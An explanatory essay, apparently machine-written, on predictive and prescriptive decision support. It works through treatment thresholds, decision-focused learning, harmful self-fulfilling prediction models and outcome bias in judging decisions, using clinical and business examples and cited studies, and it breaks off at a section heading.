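# Predictive and prescriptive decision support: judging human decisions under uncertainty while people stay accountable

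## The parts of a decision and three ways a system can support it

Decision support systems are computer programs that help people choose what to do when the outcome is uncertain. Hospitals use them for prescribing, distributors for shipping stock, and armed forces for planning, and public agencies have begun to try them on benefits claims. Some systems produce a forecast, which is an estimate, usually a probability, of what is the case or what will happen. Others produce a recommendation, also called a prescription, which states what action to take. A system can also carry out an audit, comparing the action a person chose with what a stated standard supports, given what was known at the time. One product may do all three, but the tasks are worth distinguishing because a system can forecast accurately and still recommend a bad action, and an audit can find fault with a choice that turned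 out well.

### One decision, taken apart

A clinician must decide whether to treat a patient for a possible infection now or wait. Based on the available signs and tests, the risk of infection is 10%. Treatment causes the patient 2 units of harm whether or not there is an infection. Waiting causes 30 units of harm if there is an infection and none otherwise.

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, has a name for each piece of this. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, introduce the names with a homeowner who is wondering whether to insure against a hurricane. What the decision-maker can do are her actions. The ways the world may turn out, over which she has no control, are the states, and each state has a probability. An action and a state together fix an outcome, and a utility is a number for how desirable that outcome is. For the clinician the table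 looks like this, with harm standing for utility with its sign reversed, so that less is better:

| | Infection (10%) | No infection (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 2 units of harm | 2 units of harm |
| Wait | 30 units of harm | 0 |

Gilboa and colleagues strictly distinguish the rows, which are actions, from the columns, which are states. The clinician's hope that there is no infection should not change the 10%. If an action could alter the risk, as precautions alter the risk of a house fire, then "fire" and "no fire" are the wrong columns. The states would have to describe how the world responds to each thing the decision-maker might do.

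The usual way to rank the actions is by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Treating has an expected harm of 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 2 = 2, and waiting has an expected harm of 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 0 = 3, so treating is better by 1 unit. The 3 units are an average over many patients, since any one patient suffers either 30 units or none from waiting. If the clinician waits with a hundred patients like this one, about ten will have the infection and the total harm will be about 300 units, against 200 if she treats them all.

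How low would the risk have to be before waiting became the better choice? At a risk of *p*, waiting has an expected harm of 30*p*, and this equals the 2 units from treatment when *p* is 2/30, or about 6.7%. Above that threshold the clinician should treat, below it she should wait. Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* recounts. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their general formula:

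P_t = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Here B is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H is its net harm to a patient who does not. In the example, B is 30 − 2 = 28 and H is 2, which gives 1/15, or 6.7% as before.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, which varies widely. Clinicians may treat suspected malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). Patients also differ, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. If this patient minds the harms of treatment twice as much, the 2 units become 4, the threshold rises to 4/30, or 13.3%, and at a risk of 10% it is now better to wait.

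Doctors mostly do this weighing by intuition, and the thresholds they act on often differ widely from the calculated ones. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that part of this gap may come from analysts who applied the formula to cases it does not fit, or who left out what the patient valued. An audit that holds clinicians to such a threshold could therefore blame them for a fault in the analysis.

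The information state is everything the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have known, when choosing. The 10% probability of infection is part of the information state because the patient either has the infection or does not, and a further test would change only the probability. A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened under an action that nobody took. If the clinician treats the patient and she recovers, no one can observe how she would have done without treatment. Similarly, a firm's records show demand only at the prices it charged, as Bertsimas and Kallus (2014) point out in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*.

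### What each kind of system produces

For this patient, a forecasting system outputs "10%". It requires data on patients and infections, but not on harms. People can check such forecasts across many patients by seeing whether about one in ten of those given a 10% forecast turn out to be infected.

A recommending system outputs "treat". To do this, it needs the forecast, the four harm figures, and a normative standard, which is an explicit rule for ranking actions. The standard can be, for example, expected utility, a clinical guideline, or a set of constraints.

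An audit needs all of that and a record of what the clinician did. If she waited, the result is that the expected harm of waiting was 1 unit higher than that of treatment. The result is the same whether the patient went home well the next day or ended up in intensive care, because neither event was part of the information state. Judging the choice by how the patient fared would be outcome bias. If the recorded risk had been 5%, waiting would have had an expected harm of 1.5, compared with 2 for treatment, and the audit would have supported her decision to wait.

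American hospitals have run something close to this on a large scale, combining a forecast, a recommendation and at least a simple form of audit. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analysed the four INSPIRE trials for patients with cancer. When a clinician in these trials ordered a broad, "extended-spectrum" antibiotic, the system estimated the patient's risk of an infection resistant to ordinary drugs, using models that drew on more than 60 variables and on records of 927,008 patients. If the risk was under 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic instead. The clinician could override the prompt for any reason. Prescribers later received personal feedback on their habits and, in the pneumonia trial, on how they had responded to the prompts (*INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial*).

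Among the 36,861 patients with cancer, days of extended-spectrum treatment fell by 17% to 27%, and Gohil and colleagues found no evidence that transfers to intensive care or length of stay were worse. Hospitals received the prompts together with education and feedback, so the trials do not show how much of the fall was due to the recommendation alone. The 10% threshold also depends on a value judgement. Under the threshold formula, it is right if the benefit of giving the broad drug to a patient who needs it is nine times the harm of giving it to one who does not. A hospital that thought the ratio was nineteen would set the threshold at 5%, using the same forecasts.

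### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive study

Researchers had long divided the study of decisions into how people ought to choose and how they do. In 1988, *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, by Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, added a third, prescriptive part. Normative research is about how an ideally rational person would choose, and its models are judged by their theoretical adequacy. Descriptive research is about how people actually think and act, and its models are judged by how well they fit the choices people make. Prescriptive research is about how to help real people, with their anxieties and limited attention, choose better, and it is judged by whether the help works in practice.

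An experiment on lung cancer, which Bell and colleagues retell, shows the difference. Patients, graduate students and physicians imagined that they had the disease and chose between two treatments. With treatment A, 10 people in 100 die during treatment, but 38 are alive after five years. With treatment B, nobody dies during treatment, but only 26 are alive after five years. When the experimenters stated the figures as deaths, 61% preferred B, compared with 37% when they stated the same figures as survivals. This effect of wording is a descriptive finding. The usual normative theory is of little help with it, since the information is identical and an ideal chooser would not be swayed by the wording. But the wording is a practical problem for someone advising a patient. The adviser can show both versions together, but people then choose much as they do when they see deaths alone. Most of those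 who learned that their answers were inconsistent wanted to change one, but were not clear which.

Bell and colleagues then try a different kind of help on an imaginary patient, Ms Jones. They represent each treatment as an urn of a hundred balls, each marked with an outcome. The balls can be matched so that 78 have the same outcome under A and B, which leaves the choice to depend on the other 22. After a little rounding against A, the question is whether she would give up the certainty of living more than one year but less than five for an even chance of dying in treatment or living at least five years. Ms Jones would, so she should prefer A. But she might object that she would be haunted by learning what the other treatment would have brought her. Neither a theory of ideal choice nor a survey of real choices settles whether the adviser should argue her out of that concern or count it as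 one of the harms. Bell and colleagues wanted a separate word for questions of this sort.

Expected utility requires a person to give a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome. Bell and two colleagues call it a myth that these numbers already exist in the mind for an analyst to uncover. The adviser and client have to build them bit by bit. Bell and colleagues were attached to the method, but they acknowledged that they could not cite a trial in which people trained in it had done better in life than a control group.

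### Three meanings of "prescriptive"

The meaning of "prescriptive" has since shifted from that definition, which was never universal. Bell and colleagues noted that some authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably, and Davis, Kulick and Egner (2005), in *Implications of Modern Decision Science for Military Decision-Support Systems*, still use "prescriptive" for how people should decide, as opposed to how they do.

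In business analytics, "prescriptive" came to mean computing what to do. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) puts the contrast in two questions: a predictive project asks what will happen, a prescriptive one what to do. The troubled human chooser has more or less dropped out. Bertsimas and Kallus define the task as finding the decision *z* that minimises

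E[c(z; Y) | X = x]

which is the expected cost *c* of the decision, given an uncertain quantity *Y* and what one has observed, *x*. In the infection example *z* is treat or wait, *Y* is whether there is an infection, *x* is the patient's signs and test results, and *c* is the table of harms. Their own case was a media distributor that ships about a billion units a year. By drawing on company records and on public data such as film reviews and web searches, their method closed 88% of the gap between a baseline and the result of perfect foresight. Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, takes the word further from its origin, and applies it to machine learning that supports automated decisions.

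When goals and data are clear, there is a good case for leaving people out of the decision. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a manager who must assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories. Software can find the cheapest of about 479 million possible assignments from a table of 144 costs, and the manager's intuition adds nothing. In their next, harder example, a fund manager wants to buy a share, and the theorist has no idea whether it will rise. The theorist can still work out what the manager would have to believe for the purchase to be the best choice, and let her decide whether she believes it. The same question is useful in clinical decisions. A clinician who wants to wait must think that the risk is below 6.7% or that the harms are not 2 and 30.

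That is close to the newest meaning of "prescriptive", in which the system also checks people's choices. Farias and Moratori (2025), in *Prescriptive Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term for systems that recommend and audit by the same norm, and they support this definition with axioms. To audit a past decision, the system uses the records to reconstruct what was known at the time, recomputes what it would have recommended, and compares this with what the person did. It may use later data to correct a faulty measurement, but not to bring in knowledge of the outcome. The person remains the accountable decision-maker. Much of what companies sell as prescriptive does not meet this definition, because nobody can inspect its reasons.

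One objection to any audit is that people do not agree on the utilities. In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, an October 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica replies that anyone who calls a decision good or bad already assumes some scale of utilities, and that writing it down only lets others see it. She suggests trying several plausible scales when people can't agree on one. This seems right, but if the verdict on the clinician changes when the cost of treatment goes from 2 to 4, the auditor has to report that.

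### Why the difference matters to the people affected

A person affected by a decision needs to know what to dispute. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two complaints. The first is that the decision got the facts wrong, as when an agency finds an eligible claimant ineligible. The second is that the known features of a claimant's case did not warrant the decision, whether or not the claimant was in fact eligible. An audit addresses the second complaint but may not help with the first. According to the paper, explaining how a model reached its output is not enough to establish either. If a system recommends an action instead of only forecasting an outcome, the person can also dispute the weights it puts on different harms.

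These questions matter to people who claim unemployment benefits in Colorado, where the state labor department has piloted AI tools to help the staff who decide claims. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) reports that the bottleneck in such work during the pandemic was finding the facts. If a tool only estimates whether a claimant was dismissed for misconduct, the official still has to apply the rules, whereas a tool that proposes "deny" has already applied them.

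Regulators also distinguish between kinds of decision support, though not always in the same way. Under the EU's AI Act, systems for certain listed uses, including law enforcement and the administration of justice, are high-risk unless they meet one of a few conditions. One condition, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), covers systems that detect deviations from earlier decision patterns and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Some audits could meet this condition. A recommendation that reaches the official before she decides could not, since its purpose is to influence her. But the condition concerns departures from past practice, while an audit in the sense used here compares a choice with a standard, which past practice may have failed to meet for years. Under the European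 Commission's guidelines, the exceptions are narrow, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to take part.

The US Food and Drug Administration for some years treated a forecast much like a recommendation. In its 2022 guidance on clinical software, the agency counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output, so the software was not exempt from regulation as a medical device. The agency dropped that statement from its January 2026 guidance and relaxed its stance on software that offers a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) interprets the change as allowing single-recommendation software to count as exempt. But FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* argues that this software still fails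 the legal test and that the agency has only chosen not to enforce it, a choice it can reverse.

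## Why a forecast does not settle what to do

For some years, the FDA assumed that a risk score was already most of a recommendation. Whether it is depends on what else a person needs before acting on it. That varies with what the score measures, and people use the word "prediction" for three different tasks.

In the most familiar kind of decision support, a system forecasts an outcome, such as a patient's 10% risk of infection. To turn that into a recommendation, someone has to add the harms and a rule for weighing them. If treatment would change the forecast outcome, someone also has to estimate by how much. A system can instead forecast what people will decide, such as that 70% of clinicians would treat this patient. That supports a recommendation only if the clinicians in the records mostly chose well, because imitating them copies their mistakes as well as their skill. A system can also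 estimate what each action would cause, such as how the patient would fare with and without the drug. To get a recommendation from that, someone only has to add values, any constraints and a rule for ranking the actions. But these estimates are hard to check because each includes the outcome of an action that wasn't taken.

### What counts as a right answer

Hüllermeier's *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* starts from this difficulty. In ordinary machine learning, the thing being forecast exists, or will exist, regardless of the forecast. There will be weather tomorrow, and a patient has a disease or not before anyone diagnoses it. The training data can therefore contain right answers against which to measure a forecast's error. A therapy, by contrast, becomes part of the patient's history because a doctor prescribes it. Identifying the best therapy would require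 knowing how the patient would have done under every alternative. Doctors' past choices cannot serve as the right answers, since they were probably not optimal and reflect the doctors' own preferences. Hüllermeier concludes that the goal should be a "practicable" decision rule that balances value, cost, complexity and fairness.

The argument holds for single patients but is easy to apply too broadly. A trial can compare two rules for prescribing across many patients, even if it can't show which drug was best for any one of them. Once people have fixed the standard and the information state, a prescription also has a right answer. With a risk of 10% and harms of 2 and 30, the right answer is to treat, though nobody can look up whether 2 and 30 were the right harms. In some decisions, hindsight also reveals the best action. A driver who later learns the travel times on every road can work out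 which route would have been fastest, because her own car barely affected the traffic.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, show that for decisions like the driver's, a forecast can replace causal knowledge. They compare a policymaker who is wondering whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one who is wondering whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The second needs only the chance of rain. If π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, the effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

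dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action on π. Its size depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires a forecast. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the outcome, which is a causal question. It is zero in the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

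The infection decision is an umbrella problem. The patient is already either infected or not when the clinician chooses, and the table of harms already includes the effects of treating the infection. A forecast that the patient will need intensive care would be different, because treatment is meant to change whether she needs it.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied a real case, hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to the earlier insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest forecast risk, the figure was 56% according to the paper's text and 43.5% according to its table. They left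 out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, in which case a forecast alone would not be enough to decide whether to operate.

Even so, the forecast was not enough to decide who should have surgery. In a simulation, the researchers reassigned operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients with a middling risk. This averted 10,512 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year, but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation averted. Others in pain would get the operations instead, and some people will think the exchange clearly worthwhile, but the mortality forecasts cannot show that it is.

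In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) argue that a decision under uncertainty needs judgment as well as prediction. In their model, prediction gives information about the state of the world, and judgment is finding out what each action is worth in each state. A bank that knows whether a card payment is fraudulent knows whether to approve it. A bank that is unsure also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. A machine might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to do a biopsy still depends on the payoffs of doing and not doing one in each case.

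Agrawal and colleagues find that improving either prediction or judgment makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment is not too difficult. They also assume that only people can supply judgment. Hüllermeier, by contrast, expects systems to learn preferences from data. But a learned preference is a forecast of what people want, and someone with the authority to set the standard still has to adopt it.

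### The better forecaster can decide worse

Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, with true infection risks of 5% and 50%. The harms are the same as before, so treating is best when the risk is above about 6.7%. The hospital can buy one of two models.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Average expected harm per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5%: wait | 50%: treat | 1.75 |
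| Model A | 8%: treat | 50%: treat | 2.00 |
| Model B | 2%: wait | 80%: treat | 1.75 |

Model A is much more accurate than model B. A is off by 3 points for one group and exactly right for the other, while B is off by 3 points and 30 points, so B's mean squared error is about a hundred times as large. But A's small error puts the low-risk group above the treatment threshold. A clinician who follows A therefore treats that group at a harm of 2 units per patient, when waiting would have an expected harm of 1.5. A clinician who follows B makes the best choice for both groups. Testing how well the models rank patients would not help the hospital choose between them, because both put the groups in the same order.

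B's advantage depends on the harms. If treatment caused 1 unit of harm instead of 2, the threshold would be 3.3%, it would be right to treat everyone, and B would be the model that misled clinicians. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains why the usual scores favour A. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, amounts to averaging regret over every threshold from 0 to 100%. Regret means the extra harm compared with the best decision. B scores badly because of thresholds between 50% and 80%, where its users would treat the high-risk group needlessly, but no one would set the threshold for this treatment that high. The paper proposes averaging only over the range that people find plausible. If that range is 3% to 10% and each threshold has equal weight, B scores better than A.

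### Training for the decision itself

For the same reason, a model that fits the data better can lead drivers to choose the wrong road. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, imagines one road with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather, described by a single number *x*. The better choice changes from one road to the other at around *x* = 1. The straight line that best fits the data puts this change at *x* = 4. Another line fits much worse but puts the change close to *x* = 1, so drivers who use it choose almost perfectly.

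One response is to use more of the forecast than a single best guess. For the patient with a 10% risk, the best guess is "no infection", which is right nine times in ten and would lead the clinician to wait. In one version of Bertsimas and Kallus's method, a planner instead finds the past cases most like the present one and picks the decision that would have had the best average result across them. If 5 of the 50 most similar patients had an infection, waiting would have caused 150 units of harm in that group and treating them all 100, so the method prescribes treatment. In a simulation of a firm that stocked five warehouses to supply twelve places, Bertsimas and Kallus's methods approached the optimum as the firm gathered more data, while decisions based on a best guess fell short however much data it had.

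Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, change what the model learns from. The usual practice is to train a model to forecast costs accurately and then hand its forecasts to an optimiser. They instead penalise each forecast by

c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)

where *c* is the true costs, *ĉ* the forecast costs, and *w\** the best plan for whatever costs stand in the brackets. This is the true cost of the plan that the forecast leads to, minus the true cost of the best plan. A forecast can be far off without any penalty if it leads to the right plan. The penalty jumps whenever the plan changes, which makes it hard to train on, so they use a smoother substitute. In simulated route-finding, a simple linear model trained this way beat a much more flexible one, even when the real relationship was far from linear.

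There is now some evidence from outside simulations. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening, and its staff can phone only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 9,000 mothers in three equal groups. One group got no calls. In each of the other two, a model chose 300 mothers to call each week for six weeks. The researchers had trained one model to forecast accurately how mothers' listening would change with and without a call, and the other to choose the calls that would keep the most mothers listening. Compared with no calls, the accuracy-trained model reduced the loss of listeners by 10% and the decision-trained model by 31%. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) had also found, in earlier experiments,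 that the accuracy-trained model made better forecasts but worse decisions than the decision-trained one. But the 2026 paper also describes an earlier trial with 23,003 mothers in which an accuracy-trained model achieved a 32% reduction, so the gap might be quite different in another trial.

Training a model for the decision is not always better, even in theory. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that, for a broad class of problems, it is better to estimate first and optimise afterwards if the model has the right form and there is enough data. Liu explains that judging forecasts only by the decisions they lead to discards much of the information in the data, which helps a model of the wrong form concentrate on what matters but is a waste when the form is right.

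Model B also causes problems when a person is supposed to use the forecast herself. Its figures are good for one threshold, but patients who mind the treatment more or less than average need different ones. The figures can also lead a clinician to tell a high-risk patient that her chance of infection is 80% when it is 50%. Any probability a system shows people should be accurate.

### Estimating what each action would cause

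A driver's choice of route hardly affects the traffic, but a shop's prices affect what people buy. For decisions of the second sort, the quantity to estimate is the outcome under each possible action, and all but one of these outcomes are counterfactual. (Sometimes the records lack even that one, a gap known as selective labels.)

In *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026) used forecasts to choose prices for an airline's premium seats. They used past bookings to estimate how likely each kind of customer was to buy at each price, then multiplied each price by that likelihood to get the expected revenue. They then searched for the pricing rule with the highest expected revenue that met the airline's constraints and fitted into a decision tree small enough for staff to read. In a 17-week pilot, revenue from these upgrades rose by 6.9% per booking. The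 airline could not randomise, so the researchers compared the results with a mix of cases without the new pricing, weighted to match the trend before the pilot.

The estimates depend on two assumptions that a sales forecast would not need. The records must include everything that influenced both the price and the purchase, and every kind of customer must have had some chance of being offered every price. Drissi and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for prices, which airlines set from recorded data. It is much less safe for medical treatment, because doctors often act on something they saw but did not write down. The study's objective was also the airline's revenue, so a regulator who gave weight to what passengers pay could accept every estimate and still want a different rule.

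### How an accurate forecast can do harm

People who act on a forecast as though it estimated the effect of treatment can harm patients and still see the forecast confirmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that has been offering radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

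In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with it but only 20 without. Withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours therefore lowers their survival from 40% to 20%, while survival among the others stays at 60%. The model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. A hospital that monitors its model this way will think the model has improved, even though 20 more people have died.

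The reverse also happens. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients with the highest forecast risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, the forecasts look less accurate, and the hospital may drop a model that was saving lives. Requiring forecast risks to match observed rates both before and after the model comes into use does not help either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which passes that test has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the tumour example, the rates for fast tumours would no longer match, which would alert the hospital to a change but not show whether it was for the better.

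These proofs cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, ordinary treatment effects were enough to produce harmful models with a rising AUC. Doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best check is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They also recommend building models that forecast the outcome under a specified treatment, which is again the causal task.

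### From forecast to action

The distinction between prediction and prescription does not separate products very sharply. Nearly every recommendation contains a forecast, as the airline's prices contain estimates of who will buy. A forecast becomes a recommendation once a hospital's protocol attaches a threshold to it, and decision-focused training builds the consequences of decisions into the forecast itself. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that anyone who introduces a predictive model into an institution should evaluate it as a policy change.

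The distinction between prediction and prescription works better for claims than for products, because each claim needs different evidence. Infection rates among similar patients can show that the 10% estimate was wrong. A trial can test whether the drug prevents the harm, but whether its side effects should count as 2 units or 4 is partly for the patient to decide. One system may make all three claims and be wrong about any of them.

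More steps follow before anything happens to the patient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and calls for a record that links them. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists what comes between an AI output and its effect, including people's authority, physical constraints and delays. In the infection case, the system forecasts 10% and recommends treatment, the clinician orders the drug, and a nurse gives it that afternoon, unless the pharmacy has run out.

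Real systems have failed at different steps. Liu and colleagues cite a failure of forecasting, in which a widely used sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They also describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers received a tool that used estimated effects to suggest the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even perfect suggestions would have changed little. Anyone who audits the clinician needs to know which step went wrong. If she ordered the drug at once and the ward gave it six hours late, her decision was sound, but this could not be seen from a record of only the forecast and the outcome.

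## Judging a decision apart from its outcome

Decision analysts hold that a decision should be judged on the information available when it was made, not on its result. A clinician who orders the right drug at once may still lose the patient, and a patient whose clinician wrongly waits will usually recover. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who compared a decision to a bet and thought its quality depended on "the stakes and the odds", a point he called familiar and elementary. Farias and Moratori make the principle an axiom of prescriptive AI. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, applies it to AI assistants for decisions that are hard to reverse, where results come late and are a poor guide to the quality of the choice.

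The infection example shows the problem with judging decisions by their outcomes. Suppose a hundred clinicians each have a patient with a 10% risk of infection, and all of them wait. About ninety patients have no infection and go home well. A reviewer who judges by outcomes will approve of those ninety decisions and condemn the other ten, though all the clinicians made the same choice on the same evidence, and waiting carried 1 unit more expected harm than treating. If they had all treated instead, he would fault about ninety of them for giving a drug with 2 units of harm to someone who didn't need it. Because he would fault the better choice about nine times as often as the worse one, clinicians who wanted his approval would learn to wait.

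### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 to the rating. Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which may have reduced the effect. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they too rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

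Raters may suspect that a physician knew more than the description mentions. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate, on a scale from −30 to 30, choices between money gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. When a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

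In their last experiment, the better choice came with the worse outcome. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and switched to the half-red deck for the second draw. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost both draws had therefore chosen better than the one who won both. Yet of the 29 students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

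These samples were small, but the main result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the ratings were 1.66 and 0.88. The failed operation in that survey apparently had the lower risk of death, 2% against 8%, so people gave the lower rating to the decision with the better odds.

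These people may not all have been making a mistake by their own standards. Most of the people Aiyer and colleagues surveyed thought the outcome should count, rating its importance above 4 on average on a five-point scale. They may have disagreed with decision analysts about what makes a decision good. But even the 44 who said the outcome should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

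Expertise seems to help only somewhat. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital safety incidents and varied only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. Among the 41 experts in patient safety, ten chose a punitive recommendation after a death and six after little or no harm. The difference is only four people, but it is in the same direction as among the public and healthcare staff.

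The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested this with real money. One player could pay to improve another's chance of a prize, and the second player could then pay to punish the first. Although the second player saw exactly how much effort the first had made, bad luck increased punishment as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Punishments were twice as responsive to effort when players had to choose them before learning the result. But when players could choose whether to look first, nearly 90% did so if it was free, and 30% would pay to see the result. Independent third parties were just as biased. An institution that wants blind review will probably have to impose it, or audit decisions before their outcomes are known. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026)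 describes an audit that checks a recommended trade before anyone knows how prices will move.

### What one ought to do, and what one is blamed for

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it but not cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to give whichever drug is the cure if "ought" depends on all the facts, but she ought to give A if it depends on her evidence, even though she is certain that A is not the best of the three. Michael Zimmerman once held that people ought to do what is in fact best, but this case helped change his mind. A conscientious doctor would give A, and it would be strange to say that she knowingly does wrong by doing so.

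The fact-relative "ought" is still useful. If a pharmacist who knows that B is the cure telephones Jill and says she ought to give B, he is right. But his call changes her evidence, and an auditor judges what she ought to have done on the evidence she had before the call.

People often assign blame according to outcomes, even when those depend on luck. Thomas Nagel imagined two drivers who are equally careless about their brakes, one of whom kills a child who runs into the road. People blame that driver far more, though only luck separates the two. Nagel called this moral luck. He found it hard to give up the principle that people are to blame only for what they control, but he saw that it leaves very little to blame anyone for, because character and circumstances are partly luck too. Legal punishment can also depend on the outcome. Brownback and Kuhn note that in Oregon the minimum sentence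 is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 for murder.

Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint. Williams thought only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, who cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Williams also described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console this driver, but would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels.

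None of this shows that the driver drove badly. A clinician whose sound decision ends in a death may owe the family an explanation and her time, and she will probably feel worse than her colleagues. She should still make the same decision for the next patient with the same signs. Decision quality alone does not settle whether an institution should hold people accountable for their process or their results.

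### When an outcome is evidence

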